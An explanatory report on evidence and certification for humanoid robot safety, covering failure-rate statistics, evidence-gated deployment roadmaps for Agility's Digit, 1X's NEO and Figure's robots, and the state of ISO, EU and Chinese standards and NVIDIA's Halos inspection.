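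The limit for critical safety functions is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show from field experience alone that Digit meets it, Agility would need 3 million hours without such a failure, 46 times its present total. The fleet of 100 robots would take seven and a half years to accumulate those hours, and by then the company would have replaced the software many times. Hours from an old version remain good evidence about unchanged motors and gearboxes, but they are much weaker evidence about a retrained controller.

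Barriers make these hours even weaker evidence of safety. Agility says that every humanoid it has deployed works behind them. A robot in a workcell can swing its arm through a spot where a colleague would have stood without hurting anyone. If the company counts only injuries, it won't record that event. A person detector also has hardly anyone to detect in a workcell, so thousands of hours can pass without testing it. If people were within reach of a moving Digit 1% of the time, only 650 hours would be relevant, and the bound would rise to 4.6 dangerous failures per 1,000 hours.

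Hours a robot works behind barriers are still useful if the company records what the robot did as well as who was hurt. Falls, dropped loads and unexpected arm movements happen whether or not anyone is near. If Digit fell once every 5,000 hours, and somebody would have been within two metres a tenth of the time without the barriers, the company could expect a fall near a person about once every 50,000 hours. The company can make this estimate before anybody is hurt, but the estimate assumes that people don't affect how often the robot falls. That is doubtful, because people bump into it, leave things on the floor and make it stop suddenly.

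For the person detector, the number of encounters matters more than the number of hours. Suppose that pickers approach the robot 20 times an hour and that the company treats every missed person as a dangerous failure. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, the detector could miss only one approach in 20 million. Proving that would take 60 million approaches without a miss, which is more than any company will stage. Two sensors that each miss one approach in 5,000 would together miss one in 25 million, and checking each sensor would take only 15,000 trials without a miss. The miss rates multiply this way only if the sensors fail independently. A picker crouching behind a trolley may be hidden from the camera and the laser scanner at once, so the company also has to test the pair together in the situations where both sensors are most likely to miss someone.

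## Safety roadmaps that tie each deployment stage to evidence

Running a robot behind barriers barely tests how well it detects people, so a company eventually has to remove the barriers on incomplete evidence. Before a customer is waiting for the robots, the company should decide how much evidence is enough and record that decision in a dated plan called a safety roadmap.

### The parts of a roadmap

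Roadmap stages are ordered by exposure, meaning who can get near the robot and how much they know about it. They usually run from the laboratory to a workcell, then to space shared with trained workers, public places and finally homes. After the workcell, each stage removes a protection. Shared aisles have no barrier. In a shop, the company can't assume that the people near the robot are trained, or that they are adults. At home, there may be nobody who knows how to stop the robot, and some of the people near it will be asleep. Agility Robotics adds a useful stage between factories and public places, in the back rooms of hospitals and shops, where only trained employees go.

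Each deployment stage needs evidence that could show the robots aren't ready. "No falls in 30,000 hours" is a better gate than "complete safety testing" because a single fall means the robots haven't met it, whereas the team decides when testing is complete. One named person has to produce the evidence, and someone else should judge it. A stage's planned date is only a forecast of when the evidence will be ready, so if the date comes first, the stage should start only once the evidence is ready. The roadmap also needs a rule for changing it and a list of events that send the robots back a stage, such as a sensor failing to detect a person.

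### A one-page example

This is how a roadmap might look for the hypothetical warehouse humanoid, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage and people nearby | Evidence needed to enter | Owner | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: trained engineers | Signed risk estimate for each type of test; both kinds of stop work in 100 of 100 trials | Worker safety lead | January 2027 |
| Workcell: nobody inside while the robot has power | The barrier holds when the robot falls against it; opening the gate stops the robot in 300 of 300 trials | Product safety lead | June 2027 |
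| Shared aisles: trained adults | 30,000 workcell hours without a fall; every measured force on the chest below 280 N; each person sensor detects 15,000 of 15,000 approaches, and the pair passes the hardest scenes | Product safety lead | June 2028 |
| Public places: anyone, with an attendant | 100,000 hours in shared aisles with no contact above the limits; contact limits for children that an outside specialist accepts; sensor tests repeated with child-sized dummies, prams and wheelchairs | Product safety lead | Late 2029 |
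| Homes: anyone, unattended | One adult can free a trapped person without help; outside testers fail to take over the robot remotely; the robot passes staged tests with hot drinks, stairs and pets | Product safety lead | None set |

The head of safety approves every change to this page in writing, with the reason and a new risk assessment. Everyone who relied on the old version receives the new one.

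The robots return to the previous stage if someone is injured, or if a robot fails to detect a person or falls within 2 metres of one. They stay there until the head of safety agrees to a restart.

The figure of 30,000 hours comes from a decision about risk. Suppose the company will accept at most one fall within two metres of a person per million hours, and expects somebody to be that close 1% of the time. The highest fall rate it can allow is then:

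(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ 0.01 = 1 fall per 10,000 hours

By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 hours without a fall. Ten robots each working 4,000 hours a year would reach that total in nine months, provided nobody makes a major change to the balance software in the meantime. One fall would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Restarting the count at zero after each fall would be too lenient, because even a robot that falls too often will eventually go 30,000 hours without falling.

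The 1% is a guess until robots and people share an aisle. The team should measure it in the first weeks, because if the true figure is 5%, falls near people could be five times as frequent as the company agreed to accept.

The home row has no date because this robot may never qualify for home use. A robot heavy enough for warehouse work may be too heavy for one adult to lift off someone it has fallen on.

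### Honest revisions and silent downgrades

A company should expect to revise its roadmap as it learns. Suppose it halves the robot's weight. The team repeats the risk assessment, finds that a fall now releases half the energy, and proposes 15,000 hours instead of 30,000. The head of safety signs the new version, and the old one stays on file. Anyone who still thinks 15,000 hours is too few can see the reasoning and dispute it.

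Now suppose the robot stays the same, but a customer wants delivery by March and somebody changes 30,000 to 15,000 in a spreadsheet. The two edited roadmaps would look identical, and only the record of the change would distinguish them. Such a record could also show whether Figure "gutted" the plan it had shown investors, as Gruendel alleges, or revised it for a good reason.

A company can also weaken a gate without changing its numbers by renaming the deployment. If it calls paying customers "testers", or a robot in a shopping centre a "demonstration", the team may decide that the rows for homes and public places don't apply yet. Defining stages by who is near the robot, rather than by what the company calls the project, prevents most of this.

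A company that delays a deployment stage but keeps its evidence requirements needs to provide little more than a note, while one that brings a stage forward needs a safety reason. In 2025 Figure brought forward its plan to test robots in homes. EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* quotes Adcock's explanation that Helix was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated". Faster progress is a good reason to expect a useful robot sooner, but it is little evidence of how hard that robot can hit someone.

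### How Digit acquired its safety system

Agility Robotics' published history of Digit is the fullest public example of a company working through these stages. The company wrote the account itself and gives no test results or injury figures, but it does admit to a design that went wrong.

By its third generation, Digit's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. That works if somebody is watching, reacts in time and has a working connection. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when it lost communication with the controller.

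Agility next put the safety controller on board. It is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that can step in when the main software makes a mistake. A lost connection now triggers a controlled, category 1 stop. Agility also gave customers' staff a handheld control pendant so they can intervene.

Agility decided that this was still not enough to protect people nearby, so it kept every deployed Digit in a workcell. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, complains in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the 150 enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

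### Digit 5 and its dates

Digit 5, which Agility announced on 15 September 2026, is meant to work outside a workcell. Agility's goal is what it calls cooperative safety, in which the robot shares space with people at a safe distance without physical barriers. This is narrower than collaborative safety, which Melonee Wise, then an Agility executive, described to Tech Briefs as a person and a robot being able to touch the same piece at the same time.

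Digit 5 moves aside or waits when it detects someone at a distance, and may sit down if they come very near, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the robot uses several types of vision-based sensors but would not say exactly which, and described the safety file as still in preparation. A customer would need more detail about the sensors, because different kinds of cameras can all fail in the same dark aisle.

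Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics to supply a safety layer outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot, and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. For example, a sensor on the end of a shelf could detect a person whom the robot can't yet see. But this makes safety depend on communication again, as Digit's external controller did. A network fault could make dozens of robots in a fleet sit down at once, possibly across an escape route, so the roadmap for a large site needs to include a test of this scenario.

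Agility's dates have slipped:

- In October 2024 Wise promised that its robots would be "out of the cage in 18 to 24 months", as Roberts (2024), in *Humanoid robots to work alongside people in 2 years or less*, reports. That meant between April and October 2026.
- In early 2025 Peggy Johnson, the chief executive, said Agility would demonstrate robots outside a workcell later that year, according to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* The company's published history does not mention such a demonstration.
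- In March 2026 Agility Robotics said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026.
- At the September launch, early access moved to the first half of 2027 and general availability to the end of that year, techAU reports.

Early access is therefore three to eight months later than the end of Wise's range. A working roadmap delays release when the evidence isn't ready, which is far better than shipping on time without it. But a late motor supplier could equally have caused this delay. Agility has published its stages but not its gates, so outsiders can't tell what caused the delay or whether the gates have changed since 2024.

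### The case for starting in industry

Diez says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". In a factory, Agility can check its assumptions about the floor, the lighting and the people. The people are adults trained by their employer, and someone on each shift can hold the pendant. A factory is therefore a much better place than a home to discover a fault that testing missed. Agility also argues that each level of safety opens a larger market, which pays for the evidence needed at the next level. That gives the company a commercial reason to do the safety work, but only if customers refuse robots that lack it.

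The weakness of this route is that much of the evidence may not carry over. Years of factory work can show that the motors last and that the robot rarely falls on a level floor, but not what it does when a toddler grabs its leg. Digit's 65,000 hours are limited evidence even for Digit 5 in a warehouse, because the earlier robots at the parts maker Schaeffler couldn't detect people.

Designing for industrial customers may also make robots less suitable for homes, because these customers want heavy lifting. Claims Journal reports that Agility raised Digit's capacity from about 35 to 50 pounds (16 to 23 kg) between its fourth and fifth generations. Digit 5's 129 kg body almost certainly makes it unsuitable for a home, even if its software one day becomes good enough.

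### The case for starting at home

1X based its approach to safety first on the robot's body. NEO is light and soft, and it moves slowly, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that its synthetic tendons limit the force it can exert by accident. This fits ISO 12100's preference for removing hazards through design. It is also a better argument for NEO than any claim about how well its AI behaves, because a robot too weak and light to injure anyone seriously would not need a perfect person detector.

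However, NEO can carry 55 pounds (25 kg) and lift up to 154 pounds (70 kg), according to SlashGear. Holding up 70 kg takes about 690 newtons, nearly five times the 140 N limit for sustained pressure on an adult worker's chest. The lift probably uses both arms and the legs, and software may limit the arms to much less force when people are near. But then safety still depends on software as well as the tendons. 1X could settle the question by publishing the greatest force that one arm can apply to a trapped person after a software fault.

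1X also argues that homes are better for training than a factory because they differ from one another and change every day, as SMARTmania explains. The company's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes and the robot improves, though sharing data is optional. The same logic applies to safety, since a company will learn about household accidents mainly in homes. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving firms in the systems they need to learn from failures. Cass's employer has an interest in that view, but if he is right, data from homes will be of limited use until 1X can turn each failure into a fix and a new test.

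1X blocks NEO from cooking at first, and owners can mark rooms as off limits. The remote sessions with 1X staff serve more to help with chores than to supervise safety, because nobody from 1X is watching the rest of the time. These sessions can also lose their connection. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its remote operator apparently disconnected, so buyers have reason to ask what NEO does if the Wi-Fi drops while it is carrying something.

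In April 2026 1X (2026) announced that robots from its Californian factory would go first to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, with customer shipments planned for later in the year. This outlines a roadmap, but 1X has not published what a robot must achieve to move between stages. It is also unclear whether customer deliveries have begun. In October, Market Business News described American deliveries as planned, whereas Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, says initial consumer deployments have begun. In the April announcement, 1X promises the "world's safest" humanoids but gives no measurement to support the claim.

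The missing gates matter more as the fleet grows. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 robots in five days and wants capacity for over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. If 10,000 NEOs each worked two hours a day, they would accumulate 7.3 million hours a year. Suppose 1X had first tested 100 of them in employees' homes for six months, at the same two hours a day, without a serious injury. Those 36,500 hours could not rule out a rate of about 8 serious injuries per 100,000 hours, or 600 a year across the fleet. The true number would probably be far lower, but the test would be too small to show it. A home-first roadmap therefore needs gates on the number of homes as well as on the kind of place, perhaps at 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 homes, with a review of falls and contacts before each increase.

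### Figure's mixed route

Figure planned to enter commercial work before homes, according to Contrary Research, but now pursues both. BMW announced a project with Figure 03 in June 2026, Genbeta reports, while Figure was developing the same model for households. Figure's design case partly resembles 1X's, as both include soft coverings, but Figure 03 also has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingers, which help when its arm blocks its view.

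Adcock said in November that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he could not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) adds that consumer sales would follow only once Figure had proved the robots safe and reliable, and that customers would probably lease them. Leasing would make it easier to recall a dangerous robot. Figure is right to make sales conditional on safety and reliability, but the condition still needs numerical thresholds and someone other than Adcock to decide when Figure has met them.

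The evidence Figure has published is mostly about what its robots can do. The 30-home trial covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Figure used a fixed version of the software for each task, which is good practice because each result can then be tied to a specific version. But Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would also have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

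Figure also ran a cable-powered robot on a treadmill for nine days, covering 560 km and 1.2 million steps, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. This is useful evidence about joints and motors, but the test did not include toys on the floor or people walking in front of the robot. techAU's *Figure show off dozens of humanoid robots walking the campus* describes a later video of dozens of Figure 03 robots walking among people at the company's headquarters, indoors and outdoors. The video shows that Figure is confident enough to do this, but not what evidence supports that confidence.

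### What would favour one route

Force measurements could settle much of the argument over whether humanoid robots should start in homes. If tests with child-sized dummies and deliberately faulty software showed that 1X's or Figure's robot can't seriously injure someone by striking, squeezing or falling on them, it would be reasonable for the company to start with simple chores in homes. The company would still need separate evidence for hazards involving hot liquids, fire and intruders. If the robot can cause serious injury, safety depends on its detecting people and behaving well around them, and the company should first build a record of it doing so among trained adults.

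Agility's route needs a different test, one that shows whether experience at one stage predicts what happens at the next. Before removing the barriers, the company could forecast how often Digit 5 will fall, fail to detect a person or make unplanned contact, then publish the forecast beside the results from the first 10,000 hours in shared aisles. A close match would support using industrial experience to plan for shops and hospitals. If contacts were ten times as frequent as forecast, years in factories would be much less useful as preparation for homes.

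Until somebody publishes such results, the industrial-first order is safer, because the robot's mistakes happen near trained workers whose employer has a duty to protect them. A light robot could also follow this order by spending a year in the back rooms of hotels or hospitals, among beds, trolleys and untidy floors. Its maker would then learn how often it falls near people before it is used around children.

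## What can be certified today, and what a certificate shows

Customers rarely see the test results behind a safety roadmap. More often they get a certificate, or a line in a press release that sounds like one. Companies use "certified" to mean several different things. No published safety standard fully covers a walking humanoid, so a certificate for one applies to some of its parts, to one site, or to requirements written for other machines.

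### What companies mean by "certified"

A component certificate covers one part, such as a laser scanner or a safety controller. An outside laboratory confirms that the part does its job with a stated reliability. The certificate does not cover whether the robot maker has mounted the scanner where it can detect a crouching warehouse worker.

A whole-product certificate covers a machine as it leaves the factory. The MR-1, an industrial arm that works without a fence, has one. According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the testing company SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1, which covers the industrial robot itself, and ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems. The arm lifts 5 kg, reaches 90 cm and moves at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed its hand would cross its reach in about a tenth of a second,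 so the arm has to slow down before anyone gets close. The sensors that trigger this are built into the MR-1, and Mantis Robotics says all of its safety features are certified, so the certificate is more useful than one for a bare arm.

SGS Fimko's certificate for the Mantis MR-1 arm doesn't cover what the customer puts in the gripper. An MR-1 holding a knife needs a new risk assessment under the part of ISO 10218 that deals with applications. Mantis promotes its detection technology for robots "in any form", including humanoids, but SGS Fimko certified an arm, which does not have to keep its balance.

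In a field evaluation, a laboratory inspects a machine where the customer has installed it. In a declaration of conformity, the maker takes responsibility for meeting a law or standard, sometimes without any outside check. "Designed to comply" is an even weaker claim, since it describes what the engineers intended, and perhaps nobody has checked the result.

A certificate can also cover only part of the standard it names. In February 2026 SGS announced an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification" for a robot arm from the Chinese company Dobot. The assessment covered access control, secure communication and software updates. Dobot lists separate certifications for functional safety and contact limits, but a buyer who noticed only "ISO 10218" might think the cybersecurity certificate covered contact force too.

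| Claim | Who checked | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component certificate | An outside laboratory | One part | Whether the maker installed and connected it correctly |
| Whole-product certificate | An outside laboratory | One model, against a named standard | The customer's tools, loads and layout |
| Field evaluation | An outside laboratory, on site | The machine as installed there | Other sites and later changes |
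| Maker's declaration | The maker, sometimes with an outside body | Conformity with a law or standard | Often, whether an outsider would agree |
| "Designed to comply" | Possibly nobody | The maker's intention | Whether the robot complies |

Figure's emergency stop would have belonged in the first row, but the company allegedly abandoned the certification. A certificate would have covered only the stop.

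### Digit's field evaluation

Agility Robotics' Digit passed a field evaluation at an online retailer's fulfilment centre in 2025. The inspectors came from a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), a private laboratory that OSHA recognises to test and certify products. Agility's *Digit Passes OSHA-Recognized Safety Field Inspection at Ecommerce Customer Fulfillment Site* describes such evaluations as covering mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Agility says the result let it extend Digit's work from tasks at automated sorting walls to recycling the plastic totes that hold goods.

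A field evaluation has one advantage over a product certificate for a customer, which is that the inspector sees the actual aisles, racks and floor. But the result applies only to that site, as Agility Robotics acknowledges. The company still says that passing "proves that Digit is ready for real-world applications" and calls the robot a "regulatory-approved asset", although OSHA recognised only the laboratory and not the robot. One successful inspection is reasonable evidence that Agility can prepare a site to an inspector's satisfaction, and several at different sites would be much better evidence.

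Agility's announcement does not name the laboratory or give the pass criteria. Agility lists six standards that its experts and partners identified as important, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, but does not claim that Digit is certified to each. It has also kept every deployed Digit in a workcell, so the inspectors evaluated a robot separated from people by barriers. Digit 5 would need a new evaluation to work in an aisle shared with people, and the earlier result would be little help in predicting the outcome.

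### What performance level d promises

Mantis says its arm's safety functions reach "performance level d". ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from a, the least reliable, to e. At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, for instance because a stuck relay keeps the stop signal from reaching the motors.

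For a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, the range works out as follows:

1,000 × 5,000 = 5 million hours a year

5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.5 dangerous failures a year

5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5 dangerous failures a year

A customer with 1,000 robots should therefore expect one safety function to fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between once every two years and five times a year. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person needs the function before the robot or a technician discovers the fault. In the warehouse example, pickers approach the robot 20 times an hour, so if a fault in the person-triggered stop went unnoticed for an hour, someone would almost certainly approach the robot during that time.

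"Level d" on a data sheet also describes each safety function, not the whole robot, and the MR-1 has 47 of them. If all 47 were at the weak end of level d and failed independently, 1,000 arms would have 235 dangerous failures a year, or about one per arm every four years. The real total would probably be much lower, because the functions share sensors and processors, and makers usually aim for the better end of the range.

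Certified components don't necessarily make a certified function either. Suppose a scanner, a controller and a set of brakes have dangerous failure rates of 3, 2 and 6 per 10 million hours. Each is within level d, whose limit is 10. A stop that needs all three has a combined rate of 11, which puts it in level c.

Assessors calculate these rates from component failure data, the number of duplicate channels and how well the system tests itself, so a new product can have a performance level without first running for a million hours. But the calculation covers only failures of parts, so a level d certificate for Digit's sit-down response would not show how often its cameras miss a person or whether it can sit down safely.

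### The standards, finished and unfinished

To certify a whole humanoid, a laboratory needs a standard to test it against. As Prather and Keller observe, most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stands up by itself. The documents closest to humanoids divide up the subject by where the robot works:

| Document | Robots covered | Status in 2026 | Main limit for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
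| ISO 10218:2025, and its American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published | Little help with balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition published, revision at final draft in June | Excludes industrial and medical use |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Published | Not aimed at factory work |
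| IEC 63682 | Household robots | Draft for comment in January | Unfinished |
| ISO 25785-1 | Dynamically stable industrial robots | Committee draft in June, publication aimed at 2028 | Excludes homes and public places |
| TR R15.108 | Dynamically stable industrial robots | American technical report | Guidance, with no requirements to certify against |
| ISO 25874 | Service and industrial robots together | Working draft | Common requirements only |

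ISO 25785-1 is the standard that most directly addresses a walking robot in a factory. Its published scope includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. A hospital storeroom would probably qualify, but a ward would not. The same humanoid would be within the scope in a shop's stockroom and outside it on the sales floor.

The scope also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, and hazards from working in freezers and from carrying loads such as acids and molten metal. The first part covers only the robot, and a second part, on applications, is to follow. When the first part appears, a warehouse operator will therefore still have no finished guidance on integrating a balancing robot into its aisles.

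Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in February that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. Franklin called that fast for a standard. By comparison, The Robot Report notes that the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. After the committee draft, the standard must pass two votes, either of which could delay it. Each requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026).

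The revised service-robot standard is much closer to publication. According to ISO, the revision addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people and adds information on functional safety. IEC is preparing IEC 63682 for robots used in homes, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists the draft under domestic safety. ISO 25874, now a working draft, might eventually reduce the differences between factory and service rules by setting requirements common to both.

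### Who writes the rules

People from the companies that will have to meet these standards do much of the work on them. Novanta, which supplies robot components, helps draft ISO 25785-1. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta says that taking part gives it "early visibility into emerging market expectations and regulatory direction" and describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as one of the drafting group's main challenges.

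Makers may agree on requirements they can already meet, or leave out numbers that would exclude somebody's product. Agility's Peggy Johnson has urged American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). If legislators followed that advice, there would be no stricter law to make up for a weak standard.

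The usual defence of letting robot companies help write ISO 25785-1 is that few people outside them know how balancing robots fail, and that no company can write the text alone. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and Franklin stresses that the process is open and depends on consensus. Competitors have a reason to object if a clause favours one company's design. ISO also reviews its standards at least every five years, so mistakes can be corrected.

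This reply addresses favouritism between companies better than it addresses a weakness they all share. Every maker of a heavy two-legged robot would benefit from a lenient limit on falls, while the warehouse workers and bystanders who would bear the risk are unlikely to have many experts representing them. National bodies can vote against a weak draft, but they also rely largely on industry for expertise.

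Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, provided someone can measure the outcomes. Prather and Keller's study group proposed that the standards body ASTM develop test methods, IEEE develop performance metrics and ISO set safety thresholds. If ISO 25785-1 is published before there is an agreed balance test, a requirement such as "the robot shall maintain stability" would leave each manufacturer to choose its own test and pass mark. Whether the standard sets measurable limits will be a better sign of the companies' influence than how many of them sit on the committee.

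### The European route from January 2027

In the European Union, makers can't wait for ISO 25785-1, because the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, about 16 months before the standard's target date. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006.

The maker first assesses the robot's risks and designs it to meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. It then compiles a technical file with a description of the robot and its intended use, the risk assessment, the protective measures, the residual risks, the drawings and the standards it applied. Most of the release records described earlier could go into this file. The maker then completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. It must keep the file for at least ten years. National authorities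 can ask for the file, including the source code if they need it to check compliance, but under the regulation customers are entitled only to the declaration, the instructions and safety information.

Some of the requirements are hard for a balancing robot to meet. For example, a fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but a two-legged robot may fall if a knee motor fails in mid-stride, however good its software is. Where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. A company with a two-legged robot would probably need to explain in its technical file why a wheeled base would not do the job. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard either. The earlier Digit, which fell when it lost contact with its external controller, would have struggled to meet that requirement.

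Humanoids are not on the regulation's list of machines that need special assessment procedures, so the maker carries out the assessment itself. A company could therefore put the CE marking on a walking humanoid that no outside body has examined, even though no standard fully covers the robot. The maker remains legally responsible, and an authority can challenge the file, but that challenge may come only after someone is hurt.

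A customer can tell the two situations apart by the CE marking, which is followed by an identification number if an outside body took part in the conformity assessment. These bodies, called notified bodies, must be independent of the company and the product they assess, and may not sell consultancy that conflicts with that role.

The regulation also has edges that matter to companies still running trials:

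- It does not cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype can stay outside it. A company that builds robots and puts them to work in its own European factory counts as a manufacturer and has to comply.
- A maker may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a sign makes its status clear. During demonstrations, the exhibitor still has to protect the people nearby.
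- Household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment are exempt. A home humanoid might count as one, as the regulation does not mention humanoids. 1X would need to settle this before selling NEO in Europe, because the answer determines which safety law applies.

### When a learned safety component needs an outside body

Two entries on the regulation's list concern machine learning. According to a European Parliament summary, a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It must also assess machines with such systems built in, and that assessment concerns the learned safety system. A learned controller that only chooses how to pick up a box would not trigger the rule if a conventional speed limiter protected people from it.

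The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also models that learn during development and then stay fixed. Most models in machines are fixed after development, including a person detector that its maker trains once before shipping.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading, because a frozen detector doesn't evolve by itself and the regulation elsewhere refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. But the broader reading fits the purpose of the list better. One ground for requiring an outside body is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and freezing a model does not make it much easier to predict which people it will fail to detect.

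How a robot detects people could therefore decide its route to market:

| Safety design | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| A fence with a conventional gate switch | The maker assesses the robot itself |
| A conventional laser scanner from a supplier | The supplier handles the scanner's assessment, and the robot maker handles the robot's |
| A person detector trained once and then frozen | Disputed |
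| A person detector that keeps learning at the customer's site | A notified body assesses the learned safety system |

The further rule in the second row applies to person-detecting devices and safety controllers, which are on a separate part of the list. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially accepted for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements.

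A company that plans to sell a humanoid with a frozen detector in 2027 would be prudent to involve a notified body anyway. This costs money and may take several months, but without it the company might have to withdraw its fleet if an authority adopted the broader reading. The notified body will have its own difficulty because TS 22440, the specification for AI in safety functions, is also unfinished.

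### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for such systems, so a maker should not need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

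The European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. These include requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Products that remain directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules have the same deadline, while stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

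For a humanoid maker, the dates that matter are these:

- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation applies, including its rules on self-evolving safety systems.
- Around May 2028: ISO aims to publish ISO 25785-1.
- 2 August 2028: the latest date for the added AI requirements to apply to machines.

Postponing the AI rules did not delay the Machinery Regulation. During the 18 months between the first and last dates, a person detector based on machine learning must meet the general safety requirements for machines, but not the detailed requirements on matters such as training data. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

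Under the amendments, high-risk AI alone does not oblige a maker to use an outside assessor if product law lets it assess its own product by following harmonised standards, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore matters more to robot makers, because the AI Act may not require an outside check when the Machinery Regulation does not.

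Besides being published, ISO 25785-1 would have to be adopted as a European standard. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that Europe's standards bodies plan to do this. The EU would then have to accept it as a harmonised standard before makers who followed it could benefit from a legal presumption that their robots meet the requirements it covers.

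### China's standards

China's approach is broader. In February 2026 a technical committee under its industry ministry presented the country's first national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI. 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, which relays a report from the state broadcaster China Media Group, lists six parts: common foundations, computing and intelligence, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users worked on the system.

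The system covers a robot's body, training data and models, from development through operation and maintenance. ISO 25785-1 covers only the safety of one kind of robot in one kind of place. A shared system could help China's more than 140 humanoid robot makers use compatible parts and tests, and might produce detailed requirements sooner than an international committee can.

The system's effect on safety is harder to judge. The report gives no force limits, balance tests or rules on who must check a robot, so it does not show that a buyer can yet obtain a meaningful safety certificate under the system. The ministry leading the work is also responsible for promoting the industry, and the report presents the standards partly as a means to growth. Unitree and AgiBot would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation to sell robots to European customers.

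### When a supplier inspects its own customers

Chip companies are also making certification part of what they offer. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computers, software and safety tools for robots (NVIDIA, 2026). Agility was the first company to adopt it and is building NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos Core software into Digit's system for detecting people. Agility will also take Digit through NVIDIA's AI Systems Inspection Lab before seeking final certification from another organization.

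NVIDIA describes the inspection as a series of audits. The lab gives the company a checklist, lists the unresolved points after each audit and issues a final report. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified". NVIDIA explains on its certification page that the inspection focuses on whether the company has integrated Halos correctly, and that the resulting documents support certification by external agencies. A customer could easily take "Halos Certified" to mean that an independent laboratory had found the whole robot safe.

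The American accreditation board ANAB has accredited the lab. For robots, ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) covers reviewing a company's documents against NVIDIA's own functional-safety requirements for its IGX computers. Those requirements draw on standards such as ISO 13849. The certificate does not cover tests that push a robot over or measure how hard its hand hits.

The scope for AI is more limited. The lab reviews documents against two publications, ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report TR 5469. ISO/PAS 8800 provides the requirements but was written for road vehicles, and TR 5469 sets none. Neither gives a pass mark for a humanoid's person detector.

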